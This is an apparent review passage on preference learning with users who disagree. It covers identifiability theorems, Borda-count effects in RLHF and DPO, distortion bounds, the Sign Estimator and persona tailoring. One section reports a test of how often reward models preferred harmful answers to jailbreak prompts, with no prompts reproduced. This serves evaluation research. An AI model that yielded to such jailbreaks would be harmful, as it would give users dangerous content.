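For the general case, Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem from econometrics by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. It holds that one choice from each of infinitely many people is enough to recover the full distribution of tastes, under these conditions:

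- Scores are linear in known features, and choices follow the logistic rule.
- Each person chooses among at least three answers.
- The answers vary enough along every feature, including small differences in any direction.
- People's tastes are independent of the prompts and answers they see.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough that the distribution's averages, average squares and higher moments determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

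The condition on extreme tastes is mild, but others are harder to meet. Tastes must be independent of prompts, which they aren't when people write their own, as they did in PRISM, because a vegetarian is more likely to ask about vegetarian food. Another condition requires a complete list of the features that matter in a piece of text, which nobody has. The logistic rule also matters more with three options than with two. If people tend to pick a compromise whatever their tastes, the middle answer will get more votes than the formula predicts, and two opposing camps could be mistaken for a population that doesn't care.

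Some developers already collect the data this theorem requires. The InstructGPT contractors' rankings, for example, record which answer each person put first. But OpenAI trained the reward model on the separate pairs within each ranking. If opposing camps were the same size, each of those pairs would still split 50/50 across the population, and their preferences would again cancel out.

### Binary and ternary choices in an experiment

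Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with a deliberately difficult mix of personalities. Of these users, 30% were open, outgoing and calm, 30% were the exact opposite, and 40% were conscientious and agreeable. The answers were short phrases from a personality dataset, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five traits. Each user chose once, from either two or three phrases.

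The researchers then used EM-DPO, their algorithm for finding hidden user types, to train several versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They matched each personality with the version that suited it best and measured how often that version favored the phrase the personality preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Personality | EM-DPO, choices of two | EM-DPO, choices of three | Ordinary DPO, one model for all | Separate models, true types known |
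|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, outgoing, calm | 51.5% | 58.4% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| The exact opposite | 55.0% | 58.4% | 51.2% | 77.3% |
| Conscientious, agreeable | 65.1% | 63.4% | 66.6% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts. The gains were 7 and 3 points, and both personalities remained far below the accuracy of training with known types. For the third personality, binary data did slightly better than these choices, and ordinary DPO beat both versions of EM-DPO. Being identifiable only means that unlimited data would be enough, and these results suggest that one choice per person is far from enough in practice.

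The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of cancellation. A favorite among three is preferred to two alternatives instead of one, so it gives more information about any user. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected phrases also widened for the conscientious personality (from 0.585 to 0.729), although that personality had no opposite in the population.

### What several labels from one person reveal

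Chidambaram and colleagues claim that binary choices are insufficient whenever each user supplies a finite number of them, but their proof only covers one label per user. With two labels known to come from the same user, opposing tastes no longer cancel out. Suppose again that half the users have a taste of +2 and half −2, and that the answers differ by 1. A user who judges the same pair twice will choose the same answer both times in 79% of cases, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. Detecting that there are camps is easier than recovering the full distribution of tastes, but even that is impossible with one binary label per user.

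With many labels linked to the same person, a developer can recover that person's tastes and therefore their ranking of answers. Chidambaram and colleagues show this by running the Bradley-Terry formula backward. If a person chooses one answer over another with probability $p$, the difference between their scores for the two answers is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each comparison gives one equation whose unknowns are the person's tastes. With as many independent equations as features, there is only one solution.

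The limits of pairwise labels come largely from how developers collect and store them. PRISM and Community Alignment already link each choice to the person who made it, so a developer who deletes the annotator IDs before training creates the problem unnecessarily.

A developer who knows the population's mix of tastes still doesn't know what a particular user wants. Suppose the developer has established from anonymous three-way choices that exactly half of all users want practical detail and half want to avoid it. When a new user arrives, the chance that they want practical detail is still 50%. If the tastes are +2 and −2, one choice between answers that differ by 1 raises the chance that the user belongs to the indicated camp to 88%, and a second choice in the same direction raises it to 98%. If the user instead picks the middle of three answers, the chance stays at 50% because both camps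 do that equally often, even though middle choices help reveal that the population contains the two camps.

### The reason behind a choice

Even a complete record of someone's preferences can leave their reasons unclear. The user in the earlier example, who prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak", might be vegetarian, like enthusiasm or like short answers. If the same user also prefers "Salad!" to "Go grill a burger", that doesn't show which reason is right, because the two answers differ in the same three ways. A thousand more comparisons like these would show precisely how much the user likes vegetarian food, enthusiasm and brevity together, but not which of them matters.

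Comparisons that vary one feature at a time can separate the reasons for a choice. The table shows how often three different users would choose the first answer in each pair if each user had a single taste of strength 2.

| Comparison | Difference | Vegetarian | Likes enthusiasm | Likes short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pizza!" or "Go eat steak" | Food, tone and length | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| "Steak!" or "Go eat steak" | Tone and length | 50% | 88% | 88% |
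| "Go eat steak!" or "Go eat steak" | Tone | 50% | 88% | 50% |

The method also works for users who have several reasons for their choices. For example, a user might choose the first answer 88% of the time in the pizza comparison, 73% of the time when only tone and length differ, and 50% of the time when only tone differs. These rates correspond to score gaps of 2, 1 and 0. The gap of 0 means the user doesn't care about enthusiasm, so the gap of 1 must come from brevity, and the rest of the gap of 2 from the food. This is a small case of the equations Chidambaram and colleagues describe, with three unknown tastes and three comparisons that differ in independent ways.

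A single choice doesn't give a rate, so the developer would have to ask about each kind of difference many times, preferably with different wording to keep the user from just repeating an earlier answer. The developer also has to think of the right features in advance. Someone who picks pizza because it is cheaper than steak would look vegetarian in this table, and the developer would need another comparison, such as pepperoni pizza against steak, to catch the mistake.

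The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features. Three tastes require at least three kinds of comparison, and a realistic reward model uses very many features. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that the set of responses needed from each user would grow essentially without limit as reward models become richer. Ordinary conversations also rarely provide pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, since a longer answer usually has more detail, formatting and caveats too.

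## What happens to users who disagree when their labels are pooled?

When users want different things, fitting a single score to their pooled labels produces a compromise. This compromise follows a known voting rule and can favor an answer that leaves users worse off on average.

### The voting rule inside RLHF and DPO

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They prove that when labels have hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer beats the alternatives.

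The reason is that training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For an answer $a$ compared equally often with every alternative $b$, this means

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of alternatives. The left-hand side grows with $r_a$, so an answer that wins more often overall must get a higher score. The predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong as long as the totals match. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit scores also follow the Borda order.

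If everyone had the same tastes, the Borda count would rank answers correctly. In a mixed population, it can go wrong because it counts wins without measuring how much each one matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a U.S. aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes each of them 1 point worse off and makes the 20% of users with low incomes 10 points better off. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels count against mentioning it.

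Labels partly reflect how strongly people prefer an answer, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. But the logistic curve flattens quickly. Someone who prefers an answer by 3 points already chooses it 95% of the time, so a stronger preference hardly changes the vote. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) describe a population in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 point and 30% prefer the other by a much larger amount. However large that amount is, the first option gets at least 51% of the votes.

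Aouad and colleagues also show that, when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, RLHF learns a weighted average of people's tastes that gives more weight to people who waver. In their formula, a person's weight shrinks only about as fast as their taste strengthens, so a confident person's influence levels off but doesn't disappear. This is a milder effect than the paper's conclusion that RLHF ignores the most confident people.

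Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that scores learned from pooled labels rank answers in the same order as users' average scores if individual differences from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition may nearly hold for qualities that almost everyone values, such as following the instruction. It fails when an answer matters far more to some people than to others.

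### How an answer that few people want can win

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. The last row of the table shows each summary's win rate when annotators compare all three equally often.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who strongly want long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Users who strongly want short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
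| Users who mildly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average score but wins the most comparisons. Against the long summary, its share of the vote is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\sigma(1-4) + \tfrac{1}{3}\sigma(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{3}\sigma(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.047 + 0.731 + 0.731) = 0.503$$

Users who want a long summary lose 3 points if they get a medium one, but each has only one vote. The other two types gain only 1 point each, but together they outvote the users who want a long summary. The same thing happens against the short summary, except that the first two types swap roles.

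A single Bradley-Terry model fits these votes exactly by scoring medium 0.013 above the others, so no one could tell from the labels that anything is wrong. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write each summary, and $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.1. After training on the pooled labels, the model would write the medium summary 36% of the time, compared with less than 2% if it were trained on the average scores. With a much smaller $\beta$, the model trained on pooled labels would write almost nothing but medium summaries.

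The margin in this example is thin. If the third type preferred medium by 0.9 points instead of 1, medium would lose both comparisons. The example shows that pooling can favor an answer few people want, but not how often this happens. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of averaging, along with any deliberate safety training, may be one reason tuned models seem to give safe, middle-of-the-road answers.

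### The same people can produce a different ranking

An answer's Borda count also depends on its opponents. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common user types and three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average score | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average and narrowly beats answer 1 in a direct vote. But answer 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with answer 3, while answer 2 wins only 52%. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers drawn for comparison and the other two split the rest evenly, answer 2 comes first, but raising answer 3's share to 4% puts answer 1 first. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more labels in the same proportions wouldn't change the result.

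Shirali and colleagues tested how often this could happen with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people who identified with neither party favored each possible reply, then varied how often each pair of replies would be compared. This could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions (about 20%) and the top reply in 136. In half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some replies to others was enough to change the ranking.

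In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a scale from A ("very likely") to D ("not at all likely"). With equal sampling, the Borda count put C first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. The average score put D first. Respondents picked one reply from a list rather than comparing pairs of chatbot answers, so the estimates depend on the model Shirali and colleagues used to turn those choices into scores. In about 80% of questions, the ranking stayed the same however often each reply appeared.

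In preference tuning, the developer decides which answers people compare, often by choosing which models write them. Adding another model's answers to a dataset may therefore change the ranking of the existing answers.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that learns a distribution of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts an average and a spread, like the model that Zhang and colleagues later used to look for contested pairs. Another assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. In both versions, training raises the probability that a score drawn at random for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. A wide distribution suggests that the answer's score depends on information the reward model isn't given.

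The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They mixed the two halves without marking for the reward model which pairs came from which, then measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. In the average-and-spread version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the mixture, a drop that revealed the labels' conflicting standards.

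The researchers also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
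| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of fixed scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of fixed scores, using the bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using a value near the bottom of each answer's distribution of scores, which penalizes answers that do well by one standard and badly by the other. When the researchers used the distribution's average instead, the reward model preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

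A cautious rule makes sense when one of the standards is safety, but it can handle differences in taste poorly. In the summary example, the short and long summaries each score 0 with some users, while the medium one never scores below 1. A rule based on the lowest scores would therefore favor the medium summary even more strongly than pooling does.

### Why the average score needs linked labels

Anonymous pairwise labels aren't enough to maximize the average score, and choosing that goal is itself a value judgment. Suppose about 32% of users prefer the brownie answer with packaging advice by 5 points, and the other 68% prefer the direct answer by 1 point. The vote is even because users with a weak preference more often pick the other answer, but the packaging answer is ahead by about 0.9 points on average. If everyone's preferences were reversed, the vote would still be even, but the direct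 answer would be ahead by 0.9 points. A method that uses only the votes must treat both populations the same, so it will either choose the worse answer in one of them or pick at random. The impossibility proof by Shirali and colleagues mentioned earlier covers any two or more answers and two or more user types, as long as the chance of a choice varies smoothly with the scores.

A developer can do better by recording when two labels come from the same person. DPO in effect assumes that the vote share depends only on the average gap between two answers' scores, $\bar\Delta$. Shirali and colleagues add a correction for how much this gap varies from person to person:

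$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Here $\sigma''$ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. The medium summary is 0.33 points behind the long one on average, so the uncorrected formula predicts it would get 41.7% of the vote. The corrected formula predicts 48.9%, much closer to the actual 50.3%.

This variance reflects stable disagreement, so estimating it requires several labels linked to the same person. In the summary example, the medium summary gets 50.3% of the vote against the long one, but a person who has chosen it once would choose it again 71% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes, the two figures would be equal. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how a person's choices on different pairs are related, then use it to estimate how often one person would make the same choice twice, so nobody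 has to judge the same pair again.

In a simulation with 40 possible answers and three user types, ordinary DPO favored the compromise between the types, while the corrected version favored the answers with the highest average score. Making the correction stronger than the theory calls for improved the results further, which suggests that the approximation leaves out part of the effect.

### Why disagreements have to go

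Even with a label from every user type on every pair, it is hard to learn the average directly. Shirali and colleagues found a version of DPO that does so, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If $\Delta_u$ is the amount by which type $u$ prefers the long summary to the medium one, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose long})}{P(\text{all choose medium})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

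The three gaps are 3, −1 and −1, which add up to 1, so a unanimous vote for long is 2.7 times as likely as one for medium. Unanimous votes therefore favor the summary with the higher average, even though medium narrowly wins the ordinary vote. But the three types agree only 9% of the time, so training only on unanimous votes would discard the other 91% of the data.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three user types, no loss that trains the language model directly on such labels can use pairs on which the types disagree and still be guaranteed to find the best model for the average user. A developer can use all the labels by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO, but this requires knowing each annotator's type.

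Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-vote method on the open model Llama-3-8B. They used answers from HH-RLHF but replaced the human labels with those of three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length answers respectively. The reward model ranked answers in the same order as the true average score in 89.6% of test cases with ordinary pooling and 93.9% with unanimous labels. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

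These gains required many more votes, which the percentages don't reflect. For each pair, the researchers kept drawing new votes from the three simulated types until all of them agreed, so the method kept every pair. A developer would have to pay real annotators for each round, and would first have to find out which type each one belonged to. Their tastes would also depend on more than length.

### How much pooling can cost in the worst case

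*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by dividing the best average score any model could achieve by the trained model's average score. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users are always at least half as well off, on average, as they could have been.

Every user's scores run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u_x - u_y))$. A larger $k$ means that choices follow the scores more reliably. With $k$ at 5, someone who scores one answer 1 and the other 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. If each user supplies one label, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

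$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

This is about 2.5 when $k$ is 5 and about 5 when $k$ is 10. To see why, suppose that 20 users in 100 score one special answer 1 and everything else 0. The other 80 score the special answer 0 and everything else 0.1. When $k$ is 5, every pair of answers splits the votes almost exactly evenly. The special answer is worth 0.2 on average and the others only 0.08, but a method can't tell from the votes which one is special. With many answers to choose from, it would almost always guess wrong.

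Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lower limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. The table shows how the methods compare when $k$ is large.

| Method | Distortion if the model can move freely from its starting point | Distortion if it must stay close |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one label per user | About $k/2$ | About $k/2$ |
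| Nash learning | About $k/2$ | About $k/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | About $k$ | Can grow exponentially with $k$, or without limit |

Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion of RLHF is between about $k$ and a multiple of $k^2$ when the model can move freely. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) narrowed this range to about $k$.

The exponential failure requires an unusual dataset. Suppose $k$ is 10 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. Nearly everyone scores Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but two users in 10,000 score Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Those few users are enough to make Y beat Z slightly more often than X does. If almost every comparison involves Z, the reward model will rank Y above X, although X's average score is 500 times Y's. This matters only when the model can't answer Z instead. If the starting model almost never writes Z, the penalty for moving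 away from the starting model leaves a choice between X and Y, and RLHF picks Y.

For this to happen, Z would have to appear in the data more than 20,000 times as often as X or Y, while the starting model hardly ever wrote it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, shows that the exponential loss comes from this kind of mismatch. It studies a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores. When annotators compare answers in the proportions the starting model writes them, this version's distortion is at most a constant multiple of $k$, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. A developer therefore risks less distortion by collecting labels on the starting model's own answers than by reusing labels on another model's answers.

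Distortion measures how a method performs on the worst possible population, so a method with lower distortion doesn't necessarily do better on every population. In the summary example, the medium summary beats both alternatives, so Nash learning would also choose it if the model were unconstrained.

### Guarantees for separate groups

A model can do well on average across a population but badly for some users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list the developer draws up in advance. Groups can overlap, so a user might count as both a parent and a coffee expert. The trained model takes a user's groups as input and can answer accordingly.

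Their algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the mixes of that user's groups, collects one comparison from the user and updates each of those mixes. With enough data, the distortion within each group is no higher than the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite answer, and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Adding groups requires only slightly more data, but small groups need a larger total sample because few users belong to them.

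Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and to measure how satisfied people would be with the result. They grouped people by age, gender, coffee expertise, whether they had children and whether they worked from home, and included one group that contained everyone. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have been 8% better than what the algorithm provided, and 28% better than what Nash learning provided. Serving the four coffees at random would have left a gap of 12%, so Nash learning, which trains for the whole population, left the worst-served group worse off than no training would have.

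In a second test, a language model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas. The gap for the worst-served group was 7% with the groupwise algorithm and 36% with Nash learning. Neither test involved training a language model, and both used a short, fixed list of options. The approach also depends on finding groups whose members want similar things, and people in the same demographic category often don't.

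### Counting only which side wins

The Sign Estimator is an attempt to recover the average score from anonymous labels. Aouad and colleagues assume that people's scores are spread symmetrically around the average, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. This assumption rules out the populations in the impossibility proofs, and under it the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average score. The size of the majority is still an unreliable measure of the gap between the average scores, because it also depends on how much people differ.

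Ordinary reward models try to match the size of each majority. The Sign Estimator only tries to be on the winning side, by minimizing

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[Y \cdot \mathrm{sign}(r_1 - r_2)\big]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the person chose the first answer and −1 if they chose the second. The model gains a point for each choice it predicts correctly and loses a point for each mistake, however large the gap between its scores. Training can't follow a function that jumps from −1 to 1, so Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve and make the curve steeper as training goes on. Developers can use this loss in an existing RLHF system without tracking who supplied each label.

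If the symmetry assumption holds and scores are linear in known features, the method recovers the relative weights of those features in the average taste. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other. A standard reward model ranked the answers differently from the personas' average score on roughly 13% of the pairs, compared with just under 8% for the Sign Estimator. The estimator also did better than an algorithm that knew which labels came from the same persona and sorted the personas into two, three or five groups. The personas weren't perfectly symmetrical, so the method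 can work when its assumption doesn't hold exactly. But the personas also didn't disagree much, as two personas' chances of preferring an answer differed by an average of 10 percentage points. The version of *The Sign Estimator* published in 2026 reports that the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method on datasets of real human feedback.

Symmetry is a reasonable assumption when most people are near the average and the rest differ from it in both directions. It fails when a minority cares much more than everyone else. The summary example isn't symmetrical, because one type prefers long to medium by 3 points and the other two prefer medium by 1 point. The majority prefers medium, so the Sign Estimator would choose medium too. It would also leave out the Pell Grant, because 80% of the students would rather not read about it.

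## Can a model infer why someone would prefer an answer, and does training on the reason help?

A pairwise label doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer, and pooling many labels doesn't recover the reason. Balepur and colleagues have a language model guess it. In the first step, which they call persona inference, a large model reads the prompt and both answers, then describes someone who would prefer one of them. In the second, persona tailoring, a smaller model trains on these descriptions and the answers to learn to write for the person described.

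Neither step uses any information about the annotators, so developers can apply the method to almost any existing preference dataset.

### Writing a persona for either answer

Persona inference is a form of abduction, or reasoning from an outcome to hidden circumstances that would explain it. The model receives a prompt, a "chosen" answer, a "rejected" answer and five worked examples that the researchers wrote by hand. It then writes one sentence about the user's traits and preferences. The researchers instruct it to describe high-level characteristics and not to use specific details from the prompt or the answers. Otherwise, it could explain any choice by writing that the user wanted whatever the chosen answer contained. The researchers also aimed for personas that describe needs, interests and personality traits rather than protected attributes such as race.

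To get a persona for an answer that annotators rejected, they swap the two answers so that the model treats the rejected one as the user's choice. In the brownies example, the model might first infer a straightforward user who prefers simple answers and, after the swap, the practical user who wants advice on logistics.

Balepur and colleagues tested nine models: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B. The answer pairs came from four datasets, which define the better answer differently.

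| Dataset | Prompts | The chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Requests for advice in 14 sensitive areas, such as politics and privacy | More helpful or harmless |
| Anthropic HHH | Messages from people to a chatbot | More helpful or harmless |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Questions on Reddit forums | Got more upvotes |
| Mnemonic | Vocabulary words, with memory aids as answers | Helped students learn more |

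Some rejected answers in BeaverTails and the Reddit data are harmful or false. A persona that explained a preference for one of these would have to be something like "the user is unethical", and the researchers didn't want to train a model to please such a user, so they kept only BeaverTails answers marked as safe and Reddit answers with at least ten upvotes. Most of the remaining pairs should resemble the brownie case, where someone could reasonably want either answer. The researchers sampled 300 pairs from each dataset, which gave each model 600 personas to write per dataset.

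### Do the personas explain the choices?

Many personas can explain the same choice, so a model's persona can't be checked against a single correct one. Balepur and colleagues instead tested whether each persona matched the answer it was meant to explain. GPT-4o read the prompt, the persona and both answers, and picked the answer that person would prefer. It picked the intended answer for 91% of LLaMA-405B's personas, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Three doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, repeated the task for 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 90% of them.

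LLaMA-405B was only 6 percentage points less accurate at inferring personas for rejected answers than for chosen ones. Accuracy was lowest on Mnemonic, where the model has to infer a persona that explains why a memory aid would work for someone.

The test shows that a persona can be used to tell two answers apart, but not that it describes the annotator's reason for choosing one. "The user prefers short answers" would pass for any answer that is clearly shorter than the other, even if the annotator had chosen that answer for its tone.

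The three students also rated 80 of the BeaverTails personas. They found personas for chosen and rejected answers similarly plausible, and few of either kind described harmful traits or copied the text. They expected the personas for rejected answers to apply to slightly fewer people, which fits the idea that annotators tend to reject answers that suit less common needs. But the students were guessing how common each kind of person is, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

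Personas can also help a developer see what a dataset rewards. In BeaverTails, words such as "meticulous" and "multiple" appeared mostly in personas for chosen answers, while "concise" and "to-the-point" appeared mostly in those for rejected ones. Chosen answers in the training data were in fact longer, averaging 104 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 80 for rejected ones. In Mnemonic, where both kinds averaged 11 tokens, the difference was in style. Personas for chosen memory aids often contained "step-by-step", while "story-like" and "romantic" were typical for rejected ones. One rejected aid linked "zephyr" to "sea-fear" by describing a gentle breeze that calms frightened sailors.

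### Training a model to follow a persona

For persona tailoring, the researchers used LLaMA-405B to add personas to BeaverTails, Anthropic HHH and Mnemonic. The much smaller LLaMA-8B then learned the reverse task, which is to write an answer from a prompt and a persona. They tried three methods:

- Few-shot prompting gives the model five examples of a prompt, a persona and the chosen answer, without any training.
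- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the chosen answer word by word.
- DPO trains the fine-tuned model further with the usual loss, except that $x$ now contains both the prompt and the persona.

The DPO training sets were small, with 982 pairs from BeaverTails, 423 from Anthropic HHH and 132 from Mnemonic.

The researchers tested the models on 500 prompts per dataset, each paired with a persona. A persona inferred from a test prompt's own answers can reveal what those answers contain. For a request about hacking someone's identity, the inferred persona wanted practical advice on self-protection, which is roughly what the chosen answer offered. The researchers therefore also ran the test with borrowed personas, each taken from the training prompt most similar to the test prompt. The hacking request's borrowed persona came from a question about breaking into an email account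 and described a user who cares about legal and moral guidelines. The results below use borrowed personas unless stated otherwise.

An LLM judge called Prometheus compared the models' answers. For personalization, it judged which answer better addressed the prompt and fit the persona. It judged quality from the prompt and the answers alone. It judged every pair in both orders, and an answer won only if the judge picked it both times; otherwise the pair was a tie.

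Balepur and colleagues combine the two results into a single score. If $p$ and $q$ are the shares of personalization and quality comparisons that the new model wins, leaving out ties, the score is

$$\Delta PQ = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p-0.5}{0.5} + \frac{q-0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

which they report as a percentage. It is 0 when the two models are even and 100 when the new model wins every comparison that isn't a tie.

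On BeaverTails, the persona-tailored DPO model won 72.1% of personalization comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 9.6%. For quality, it won 36.7% and lost 38.9%. This gives

$$p = \frac{72.1}{72.1+9.6} = 0.882, \qquad q = \frac{36.7}{36.7+38.9} = 0.485$$

The personalization part is therefore +76.5 and the quality part is −2.9, which average to +36.8. The table gives the combined score of each method against the same method without personas.

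| Method | BeaverTails | Anthropic HHH | Mnemonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | +46.3 | +2.5 | +20.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +12.3 | +9.3 | +20.5 |
| DPO | +36.8 | +8.4 | +28.6 |

On Anthropic HHH, the tailored DPO model had a positive combined score despite a large loss of quality. It won 55.8% of personalization comparisons and lost 19.2%, but it won only 25.4% of quality comparisons and lost 49.4%. Models trained on this dataset also got stuck repeating themselves in about a fifth of cases, such as listing uses for celery until they ran out of space. When the researchers removed these cases, the tailored model's combined score fell to +0.7, so its gain in personalization barely offset its loss of quality.

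Some loss of quality is expected, because the judge assesses it without seeing the persona. A judge that hasn't been told the user wants detailed packaging advice may rate it as clutter. The comparison also favors the tailored model on personalization, because the ordinary model answered without seeing the persona.

### Why the training leaves out rejected answers

Every pair also provides a persona for the rejected answer, so a developer could train on both personas. The model would learn to favor the direct brownie answer for the straightforward user and the packaging answer for the practical one. In principle, this should teach it to rely more on the persona. When a model trains only on personas for chosen answers, training always favors the chosen answer, so the model can learn which answer to favor without using the persona.

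In practice, the answers got worse. Balepur and colleagues point out that the rejected answer might not serve even someone who would prefer it well. A practical user might choose the packaging answer over the direct one, but would like a better-written answer with the same advice even more. The researchers suggest that a model trained with DPO learns the faults that led most people to reject an answer, along with the features that suit a minority.

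The results on Anthropic HHH show both effects. Each row compares a tailored DPO model with an ordinary one that didn't receive the persona.

| Training data | Personalization: won / lost | Quality: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers and their personas | 55.8% / 19.2% | 25.4% / 49.4% |
| Both answers and both personas | 70.6% / 14.4% | 12.2% / 69.8% |

Training on both answers made the model follow personas more closely but greatly reduced the quality of its answers. The main version of persona tailoring therefore trains the model to produce only the chosen answer, given that answer's persona, and uses the rejected answer as the losing side of the DPO pair. The personas for rejected answers are used only in tests.

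Rejected answers were more useful in few-shot prompting. On Mnemonic, examples built from rejected memory aids scored +70.2, compared with +20.3 for examples built from chosen ones. The judge favored the resulting answers on quality by 69% to 7%, although the rejected aids had helped students less. The judge may favor different memory aids from those that help students learn.

### When both models receive the persona

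An ordinary DPO model can also be given a persona in its prompt, so Balepur and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. For BeaverTails and Anthropic HHH, they rewrote each persona as if the user had written it, such as "I am practical and prefer advice that covers logistics", and added it to the ordinary model's prompt. This didn't always help. In the paper's examples, the ordinary model suggested that a sober user hire a bartender and gave ten ideas to someone who wanted a short list.

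The table shows the tailored model's combined score in this comparison. In the first three rows, the first number in each cell is the score with borrowed personas, and the second is the score with personas inferred from the test prompt's own answers. Mnemonic's test set has no answers, so that row uses only borrowed personas.

| Dataset | Personas from chosen answers | Personas from rejected answers |
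|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | +21.3, +12.5 | +17.9, +21.3 |
| Anthropic HHH | +3.3, +9.4 | +35.6, +28.6 |
| Anthropic HHH without repetitive outputs | −10.4, −11.9 | +14.4, +20.2 |
| Mnemonic | +20.7 | +13.3 |

Without the third row, the tailored model's advantage averages 13.4 for personas from chosen answers. The paper reports an average of 23.7 for personas from rejected answers, although the individual results average 23.3. Balepur and colleagues conclude that ordinary DPO can partly serve common needs, because it learns the kind of answer most annotators chose, but rarely adapts to less common needs. They recommend personas from rejected answers as a harder test of personalization.

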